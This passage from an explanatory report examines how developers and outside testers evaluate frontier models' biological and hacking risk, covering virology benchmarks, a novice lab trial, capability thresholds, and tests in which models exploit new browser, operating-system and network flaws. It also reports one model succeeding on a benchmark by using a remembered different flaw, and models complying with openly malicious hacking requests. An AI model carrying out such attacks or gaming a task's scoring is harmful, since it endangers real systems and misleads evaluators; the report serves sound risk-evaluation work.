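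People who want to cause harm face the same obstacle. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, points out in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biological harm requires materials, equipment and physical work, whereas a model can act directly on computer systems. Retries therefore help much less than in exploit development. In Irregular's hacking example, the 41 attempts needed for an even chance of success cost about $156. If each attempt took a week in a laboratory, 41 consecutive attempts would take more than nine months.

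Evaluators can confirm that a software exploit works by running it in a sandbox, but no responsible evaluator will make a biological weapon to check a model's advice. They instead use substitutes such as exam questions, harmless experiments and written plans that experts grade. They then have to judge how well success on these substitutes predicts success at making a weapon.

There are fewer public cases for biology than for hacking. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. For hacking, Anthropic analysed 832 banned accounts. The biology cases are also harder to interpret. In *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains that sophisticated users can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and some medicines have come from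 studying toxins. A suspicious conversation shows what someone asked for, but not what they intended or whether the answer would have worked.

Secrecy makes biological cases harder to check. Anthropic could publish the OpenBSD flaw once the maintainers had patched it. A dangerous biological finding may have no equivalent of a patch, so the details may have to stay secret indefinitely. For the same reason, nobody can publish a running total of confirmed biological discoveries like the one Anthropic publishes for software flaws.

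### What knowledge tests measure

The best-known biology benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025. Its 279 questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment went wrong, and 172 of them include images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

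Models outscored the experts almost immediately. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading model in 2025 did better than 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra scored about three points lower.

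The expert baseline looks low partly because the scoring is strict. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, the experts' score of 21.6% would mean judging about 77% of the statements correctly, and the model's 61% would mean about 92%. The model is clearly better, but its lead in knowledge is smaller than the nearly threefold difference in scores.

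GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, which SecureBio designed to be harder to answer through shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its score on the original test. The model improved modestly on one of SecureBio's other knowledge tests and got worse on two. SecureBio saw no distinct step change. Its figures exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than the help an ordinary user would get.

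The VCT can still rank models, but a model's margin over the experts doesn't show how much closer it brings anyone to causing harm. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several benchmarks, has the same limitation. A reader commenting on SecureBio's article asks how anyone would prove that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, and not just better at structured tests.

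Some newer benchmarks test research judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records available at the time of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it.

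OpenAI has built tests that are closer to everyday research too. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw data, because the images and charts in scientific papers may be less ambiguous than what researchers see at work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another test, in which a model predicts 21 experimental results that the scientists haven't yet shared publicly. A model can't have memorised those results, but with only 21 of them, a few lucky guesses could change the score a lot.

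### A trial in a real laboratory

None of these benchmarks measures uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues measured it with a randomised controlled trial, which assigns access to the model at random (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

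The control group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools, which the organisers blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Before the random assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using AI. They also had safety training, but nobody taught them other laboratory skills. They got a goal for each task and had to work out the method and materials themselves, with as many attempts as they liked. The staff who graded the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

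The five tasks were a simplified model of the work of producing a virus. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which very few people in either group did.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

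The P-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if the models made no difference. By convention, a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

The main result is very uncertain. People with models were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

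The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. People with models finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among regular attenders, those with models also had a higher success rate on that task, and the difference was statistically significant. That difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because the trial compared success rates on four tasks, and chance alone would produce at least one P-value of 0.025 or lower about one time in ten.

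Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, more people completed the step in the model group than in the other group. Anyone who gets stuck early also misses the later steps, so these 21 results aren't independent evidence. In a combined analysis, added afterwards because completion rates were low, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with no benefit.

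### Strong scores, weak results

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their VCT scores, so the models could answer many questions about laboratory work. Those answers can be useful without changing the final result much. Suppose novices need both a correct plan, which half of them can work out from the internet, and practical skill, which 13% pick up in time. If the two are independent, 6.5% succeed. A model that gave everyone a perfect plan would raise this only to 13%, and a trial of this size would probably miss the difference.

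The benefit was much larger in a study by Zhang and colleagues that involved no physical work. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, using models from about the same period as Hong's. With models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time.

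The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices did not make full use of the models' ability. Experts write benchmark questions with the right terms and the relevant details, whereas novices may not know what to ask or recognise a bad answer. Hong's trial points to the same problem. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image, although laboratory problems are often visual. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

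The models' advice was also a problem in the trial, whose result is often attributed to participants' lack of tacit knowledge (skill that comes only from practice). Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. Hong and colleagues had noticed this too, especially in a task that required choosing the right materials. A model with a high average score can still make mistakes that ruin an experiment, because one wrong material can be enough.

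A lack of tacit knowledge would remain an obstacle however good the advice became, but newer models can correct wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, found that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the mid-2025 models. The trial therefore probably understates what novices could do with current models, though better advice won't necessarily lead to more finished experiments. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models.

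The result doesn't apply to trained users either. A biologist can spot a bad suggestion, ask a more precise question and do the practical work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users' skill with them will all improve.

### Newer models and expert users

Anthropic has tested more skilled people with newer models. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes an exercise with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. General biologists using the model matched the scores of specialists in the relevant field and did an estimated 72.5 working days of analysis in 16 hours.

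*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation on a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders thought that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. It would be odd if Mythos 5.2 saved only a fifth as much time as its predecessor, so the predecessor's figure of 72.5 days probably comes from different tasks or grading methods. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days is the more useful comparison.

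These exercises are more informative about expert users than Hong's trial is, but the time savings are weaker evidence of uplift because they are estimates of how long the work would have taken without the model. The participants' views have the same weakness. Of the 32 participants who used Mythos 5.2, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without it. In Hong's trial, the people without models became more confident over time that models would have helped them, while the people with models became less confident that they did.

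### Anthropic's higher threshold

Anthropic uses these exercises to decide whether a model has crossed one of its two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes them roughly as follows:

- **CB-1:** the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.
- **CB-2:** the model could do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

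Concern about the less demanding kind of help goes back to 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out significant uplift from Claude Opus 4 and released it with stronger safeguards (*System card*). By April 2026, the company thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, according to the summary of its assessment in *CB Threat Models*.

Anthropic has become less sure that its models fall below the CB-2 threshold. In June, it judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

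The threshold itself also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old wording covered helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support. Under the new wording, a model reaches the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, so a model that stays below CB-2 today might have crossed it under the old wording.

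In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 either. No team in the exercise, with this model or earlier ones, had produced a plan that scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but it cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so the exercise may understate what the model could do with better software.

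Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents, agrees with the decision. He thinks Mythos 5.2 is a modest improvement and unlikely to have crossed the threshold through this improvement alone. But Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have changed its mind. He also expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and doubts this kind of testing would reveal such a sudden jump in advance.

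His doubt is reasonable, because a feasibility score can stay low while most of the necessary skills improve. If a good plan needs sound knowledge, analysis and judgement, a model with poor judgement will keep producing bad plans however much it knows. Once its judgement improves, the score could rise quickly. The one-sentence hints in LabBench suggest models can have the necessary knowledge and need only a little help to use it.

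MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic relied mostly on the model's failures of judgement, originality and technical guidance in tests with people. A better scaffold or an expert user might make up for those weaknesses. The Mythos 5.2 exercise is somewhat reassuring because it included expert teams and their plans still scored poorly. But they had 16 hours, whereas a state weapons programme could spend years.

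Anthropic didn't make its safeguards depend entirely on the verdict. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical researchers have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. A wrong verdict on CB-2 would therefore be less dangerous than if the company had released the model without those safeguards.

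### Which lessons carry over

Most of the lessons from benchmarks of hacking ability, such as those about hints, scaffolds and unpublished tasks, also apply to biology. Evaluators should again test the stage that limits the attacker, since better answers to virology questions matter less if most people fail at the lab work.

Cost per success is a useful measure only for the parts of biology that computers can check. In one test, GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and SecureBio could score the results against the originals. Evaluators can repeat this kind of test many times and add up the cost, as they do for exploits. For laboratory work, they would also have to count materials, equipment and weeks of labour, and a cheaper model might hardly change the total.

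Evaluators of hacking risk could compare test results from the spring with attacks in the autumn. Biological attacks are too rare for that, and nobody should wait for one to find out whether the tests were right. Controlled trials of harmless work are the closest substitute, but they need to be larger. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A trial that graded how far each person got would need fewer people, because it would also use the results of those who never finished.

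## How do developers turn the evidence into a risk rating?

Developers compare the evidence about a model with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability they set in advance. A model that reaches a threshold requires stronger safeguards. A threshold can be a test score or a description of what the model can do. Scores are easy to check but go out of date quickly. Descriptions last longer, but people can disagree about whether a model fits them.

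In September, OpenAI used a description to rate GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Two outside testers' results seem to conflict. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while AISI judged that its results supported OpenAI's rating. Much of the conflict comes from different meanings of "hardened", and the rating looks reasonable.

### Scores as thresholds

Some frameworks draw lines on a scale of risk. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a yellow line gives early warning and a red line marks an intolerable risk. Developers can release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, developers have to stop until they reduce the risk. The lab tested 18 models up to July 2025, and none crossed the yellow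 line for hacking.

A warning line could be as simple as a score of 60% on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles. Anyone who can run the model can check whether it is over the line, and the developer can't easily reinterpret the line once the results are in. But the best models now solve nearly all the puzzles, so this line would have given one useful warning, when models first crossed it, and wouldn't have distinguished between the stronger models that followed.

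A fixed score threshold can also be misleading if the test is flawed. A fairly weak model can reach the threshold by having memorised answers, and a strong one can miss it because some tasks are unsolvable.

OpenAI's own tests have also become outdated. The company used to assess whether models had reached "High", the level below Critical, with a set of capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it has retired both because models saturated them. It could replace the tests without changing the threshold because the threshold describes what a model can do rather than a score on a particular test.

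Scores can still serve as indicators. OpenAI's High level for biology concerns models that could help a novice make a known pathogen, and the company has a warning threshold for each of four tests. Most of these thresholds are at about the 80th percentile of expert scores.

| Biology test | Warning line | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
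| Errors in published lab methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra crosses the line on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The test has 60 questions, so the percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered, or 86%, which is also above the line. It would be below the line only if the refused questions were much harder than the rest.

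OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution. It thinks that two of the four tests may already be saturated and that trials with people in real laboratories could change its conclusion.

### Descriptions as thresholds

The major US developers mostly describe dangerous abilities in words. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the thresholds of six member companies of this industry body, as they stood in January. In shortened form, they include:

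| Company | The threshold is met if the model... |
|---|---|
| Amazon | gives a moderately skilled person material help to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta (Cyber 1) | automatically breaks into a company-sized network that follows best practice |
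| Microsoft (Critical) | helps low-skilled people exploit major flaws, or lets well-resourced experts carry out novel attacks on hardened targets |
| OpenAI (High) | automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI (Critical) | exploits new flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a stated goal |

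A model could cross some of these thresholds and not others, even if everyone agreed on what it can do. The thresholds also require different kinds of evidence. A cyber range could show whether a model meets Meta's first threshold. Amazon's threshold and part of Microsoft's cover what people can do with the model's help, so a controlled trial would be the best test. Google DeepMind's threshold requires an estimate of harm, which no hacking test can provide by itself.

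The Frontier Model Forum finds broad agreement that a model is dangerous if it lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it carries out whole attacks without human help. It finds much less agreement on what the qualifying words mean. Companies write that a model's help must be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but they have no common measure of that help and no shared standard for what counts as a well-protected target.

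Its guidance is to decide on cumulative evidence from several evaluations, since one test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Developers should check whether the model is significantly better than existing tools at five kinds of work:

- planning attacks
- finding new zero-day exploits
- writing complex malware
- gaining higher privileges inside a system
- attacking a hardened target on its own

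The guidance doesn't weight these abilities or specify how many a model needs. The Forum says it is still unclear which combination of evidence is enough. Two developers could follow the guidance faithfully and reach different ratings.

Thresholds written as descriptions can also become outdated, though more slowly. In February, nearly every member company treated the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major sign of danger. Claude Opus 4.6 was already finding hundreds of previously unknown flaws by then, so a threshold based only on discovery would soon have covered most leading models.

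### What counts as Critical?

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build working zero-day exploits of "all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

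The definition sets no number for "many". Two successes would be remarkable, but few people would call two systems many. "Critical systems" is also vague, since it could mean software that much of the world relies on, such as a web browser, or the equipment that controls a power station.

"Hardened" matters most, because it appears in both conditions and OpenAI's High level already covers attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The boundary between the levels therefore depends partly on how much less protection a "reasonably hardened" target has than a "hardened" one. An up-to-date phone with its normal defences could be called hardened because most people can't break into it, but a security engineer might use the word only for a system with unneeded features switched off, extra barriers between its parts, and someone watching for intruders.

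When OpenAI released Astra, it explained Critical in plainer language, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems". This version omits the formal definition's "critical" and "all severity levels", and "well-protected" sounds less demanding than "hardened", so the formal wording is the one to judge the evidence by.

Neither condition mentions cost or reliability. A model that broke into a hardened system once in a thousand attempts, at great expense, could arguably meet the second condition, just as a model that did it every time for $100 would. A model can therefore become much more dangerous after reaching Critical without getting a new rating. The High level, by contrast, does address throughput, since it concerns "bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

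### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI first raised the possibility that the model had Critical ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, that it couldn't rule this out. It had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

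The company took precautions before it had a firm verdict. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, strengthened the encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Acting early makes sense when a false alarm would only delay work by some weeks, while missing a real danger could let a hacking tool be stolen or get out of control.

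On 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra met the threshold. The system card and the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, contain most of the numbers.

| Evidence | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Did it require unknown flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 browser-engine flaws | 100% | 78.5% | No |
| Rebuilt version, 20 recent flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% | No, but Astra found two |
| SEC-bench Pro, finding 183 browser-engine flaws | 85.4% | 79.1% | No |
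| Sandbox Bench, 22 challenges | 10 solved | 1 solved | Yes, in all but one |
| Expert-led work on a browser and an operating system | Exploited both | No result given | Yes |

The perfect ExploitBench score is the most striking result but among the least relevant to the threshold. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and its patch, whereas the first condition concerns unpublished flaws. The benchmark also gives full credit for a flaw if the model manages to run its own code in any of five attempts. A model that succeeded on 60% of individual attempts would exploit a given flaw at least once in five tries about 99% of the time. The perfect score therefore shows that the model can exploit all 41 flaws, but not that it succeeds on every attempt.

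Some of the coverage may come from memory. OpenAI describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw from the following year and used it to take control. The benchmark still counted the task as a success.

OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in the same browser engine. The flaws became public between June and August, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version. That would be 7.8 flaws out of 20, so the figure probably averages repeated attempts. If so, the fall from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much contamination inflated the original score, because the original counts the best of five attempts. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit.

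Comparing the models is more useful. Sol's score fell much further than Astra's, so Astra's score went from about 1.3 times Sol's to seven times. The old test had become too easy to show how far apart the models were. Astra's lead is much smaller on SEC-bench Pro, which suggests that Astra improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

While working on the rebuilt test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. Nobody had asked it to look for new flaws, and it couldn't have memorised them. This is direct evidence for part of the first condition, though Astra found both flaws in a test of one browser engine.

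### The browser and the operating system

The expert-led work matches the first condition most closely. OpenAI gave Astra source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of Astra as helpers, and told it to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts monitored the work for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

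After 29 hours, Astra had a series of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran code on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. The request gave the model a new target but no technical help, though a strict reader might still count it as human intervention.

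The episode also shows that testers can easily misjudge whether a target is hardened. OpenAI's specialists had chosen a browser as a hardened target and didn't discover that some defences were missing until the model had broken it. If they had stopped at 29 hours, the headline result would have been misleading.

Astra took less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and gain full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the model had combined flaws to do this, but two days later wrote in the system card that it had used only one. Either way, an attacker would already need access to an account on the machine, so this is only one stage of an attack from outside.

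These are strong anecdotes, with the usual gaps. OpenAI withheld the products' names while their makers work on fixes, so outsiders can't yet check the claims. It also wrote that the targets included a browser and an operating system, which leaves open whether Astra failed against others. Any failures would matter because two successes in twenty attempts would be weaker evidence than two in two.

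Astra solved 10 of the 22 challenges in Sandbox Bench, so it exploited previously unknown flaws in at least nine. The targets were programs like those OpenAI uses in its own systems, such as ones that read files or filter network traffic. OpenAI doesn't rely on any of them alone for security, because other barriers surround them. The result therefore adds evidence that Astra can exploit "many" systems, but gives little evidence that it can exploit "hardened" ones.

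### Irregular's results

Irregular tested many more targets than OpenAI's experts did. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) in FrontierCyber, Irregular's collection of challenges on real software and devices, and Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra's successes included finding new flaws in browsers, phones and databases. One flaw, exploitable in the latest release of a widely used database server, let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it.

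Irregular concluded that misuse of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. For example, Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox for the browser attack, so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox. OpenAI's browser attack included a sandbox escape.

The conditions also differed. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and a team of helpers for up to 41 hours. The difference between success on OpenAI's targets and failure on Irregular's hardest ones could be due to the targets, the resources or luck.

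The results by difficulty are odd.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly at each step from Easy to Hard. With 226 challenges split among four tiers, a gap of nine points could easily be chance. But the difficulty labels are also only predictions, and they may not suit AI models. Irregular describes the easy challenges in another set as those it expects a practitioner with limited experience to solve. A task that is hard for people because it requires reading a huge amount of code may be much easier for a model.

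An evaluator therefore shouldn't take "Astra solves 39% of Hard challenges" as a measure of how well it would do on challenges that human experts find hard. The difference between the two models' scores on the same challenges is safer evidence, since it doesn't depend on the difficulty labels.

Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges, but this doesn't establish that it is unable to break into very well-defended systems. The Elite tier probably is harder for Astra than the Hard tier, because if it had been as likely to solve each Elite challenge as each Hard one, it would have failed all seven only about 3% of the time. But its true success rate on Elite challenges could still be as high as 41%. Some of them may also have no solution, because Irregular plants no flaws.

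### AISI's Zero Energy test

In December, AISI published results from a very different kind of target, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how the network's designers considered likely attacks and put the design through a security review. Constantin reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many of the practices experts recommend to real companies. AISI planted no way in, so the models had to find one its builders had missed.

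GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

These results are reliable for this network, even with so few runs. If GPT-6 Astra's true success rate were below about 72%, it would have had less than a 2.5% chance of succeeding in all 11 of its runs. But the 23 successful runs were all against the same network, so they don't establish how often attacks would succeed on others. If the network's builders overlooked a single serious weakness, every run could have exploited it.

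Three features of the test made the attack easier than it might be in practice:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- No defenders were watching. Evasion was Astra's weak point in Irregular's tests, so a good security team might have caught it.
- A configuration error gave the models access to the internal network that AISI hadn't intended.

The third matters a lot for an attack that starts from outside, because the models may have skipped the hardest part. It matters less for a criminal who already has access, for example through an employee's stolen password.

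AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results bear mainly on the second condition. The models received a goal and carried out a whole attack. Constantin reports that they also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before, so "novel strategies" is a fair description. Whether the target was "hardened" depends on whether the term covers a network with good security controls but nobody monitoring it.

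AISI's test is also a useful check because AISI designed it independently of OpenAI and ran it after the company had reached its verdict. Repeated failures would have counted against the rating. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer, so the result wasn't certain in advance. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

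The same result would count more directly under Meta's wording. Meta's first threshold is the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice, and it doesn't require a novel strategy. Zero Energy is close to a direct test of that threshold, apart from the configuration error.

### Which disagreements are real?

All the testers agree that Astra is much better at hacking than Sol. Astra solved ten times as many challenges as Sol on Sandbox Bench and two and a half times as many on FrontierCyber. It also solved Zero Energy on every attempt, while Sol never solved it. OpenAI's decision to rate the two models at different levels therefore reflects a large difference in ability. A stricter reader could still argue that the boundary between the levels should be higher, with both models below it.

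Most of the apparent conflict over the rating comes from differences in wording. Irregular's finding concerns "fully hardened" targets, while OpenAI's threshold requires only "hardened" ones. Whether Astra has exploited "many" such targets also depends on what "hardened" means. If it includes ordinary, current products with most of their normal defences, "many" is fair, because Astra has exploited new flaws in browsers, phones, databases and an operating system. "Many" is hard to justify if only the best-defended systems count, since the published successes are then limited to OpenAI's browser and operating system.

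The second condition doesn't say "many", so it avoids the problem of counting, and its targets needn't be "real-world" ones. In September the evidence for it was thinner and came mainly from Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, in which Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%. Zero Energy made the case much stronger. Since either condition is enough, the rating is better supported now than when OpenAI announced it.

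One disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. OpenAI reports that Astra broke through the full defences of a browser's public release, but Irregular saw nothing comparable in its tests. Irregular could settle much of this disagreement by running its Elite challenges with OpenAI's setup, including the helper copies and extra time. If Astra still failed, OpenAI's two successes would look more like favourable cases. If it started to succeed, the earlier failures would have come mostly from giving it fewer resources.

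The effect of live defenders is also an empirical question, and none of these tests measures it. If Astra can always break into a network when nobody is watching, a competent team on duty might stop it, or might react too late. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether a hardened target includes such a team. Before testing a model, a developer could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing examples of targets that count as hardened and the number that counts as "many". It could update the examples as defences improve without changing the threshold.

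## How can conflicting evidence be combined?

Evaluators can combine conflicting evidence by asking how much more likely each result would be if the AI model were dangerous than if it weren't. They can then weigh the resulting probability against the burden of a precaution. Researchers have also built detailed risk models that estimate harm in dollars, but most of the inputs are expert guesses. These risk models help evaluators see which guesses matter most, but the harm estimates are too uncertain to settle a release decision.

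### Capability is one part of risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that a test of what a model can do is, by itself, weak evidence of risk. In other fields, assessing risk involves identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will cause harm and how bad the harm will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and partly indicates how often it will cause harm. Whether criminals adopt a tool also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims, is easy to use and avoids detection. The severity of the harm depends on who adopts the tool and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

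To test the argument, the researchers wrote 100 technical questions an attacker might ask a chatbot, such as how to search a computer's memory for passwords. The questions didn't mention any malicious purpose. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered at least 90% of them, and between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. When the researchers stated the malicious purpose openly, the models still complied 64% to 81% of the time.

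Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, even though those scores sound alarming. The chatbots sped up familiar techniques a little, but they didn't enable attackers to reach many more victims or a complete novice to carry out a whole attack. The models are long out of date, but the example shows how the same score can support different conclusions about risk.

The researchers measured only capability, which is the weak point of their assessment. Their views on adoption and severity were informed judgements, so another expert could have rated the risk as high from the same scores. The developments they said would change their minds included a much more accurate open model without safeguards and freely available tools that automated parts of an attack. By autumn 2026, attackers were using cheap open models with public attack frameworks, so the reasoning held up fairly well.

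Critics reply that nobody can reliably predict which skills criminals will adopt, so evaluators should track many skills as an early warning. Capability may also be the only component evaluators can measure directly before release, because no criminal has used the model yet. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework is incomplete but say researchers still have to set priorities. The two positions are compatible if evaluators measure capability, estimate the other components from earlier models and known crimes, and label those estimates clearly.

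The simplest way to include the other components is to multiply. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes this formula:

expected harm = benchmark failure rate × real-world prevalence × severity

For example, common tricks for bypassing a chatbot's safeguards appeared in about 1% of a million real conversations. If such tricks worked half the time, they would succeed in about 0.5% of conversations. The formula is meant to give only an order of magnitude.

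### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network does the same thing with many linked factors. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks for deciding when a model's hacking ability becomes intolerable. Each factor is a node with a few possible states, such as "low" and "high", and a probability for each state. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probabilities of the second. When new evidence changes one node, the software recalculates the others.

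Experts help choose the network's nodes and arrows, and they supply probabilities where data are missing. The network's builders can decide how many real observations an expert's opinion should count as. Suppose an expert puts a probability at 30% and the builders give that opinion the weight of ten cases. If the event happens in 20 of 40 real cases, the combined estimate is (3 + 20) / (10 + 40), or 46%.

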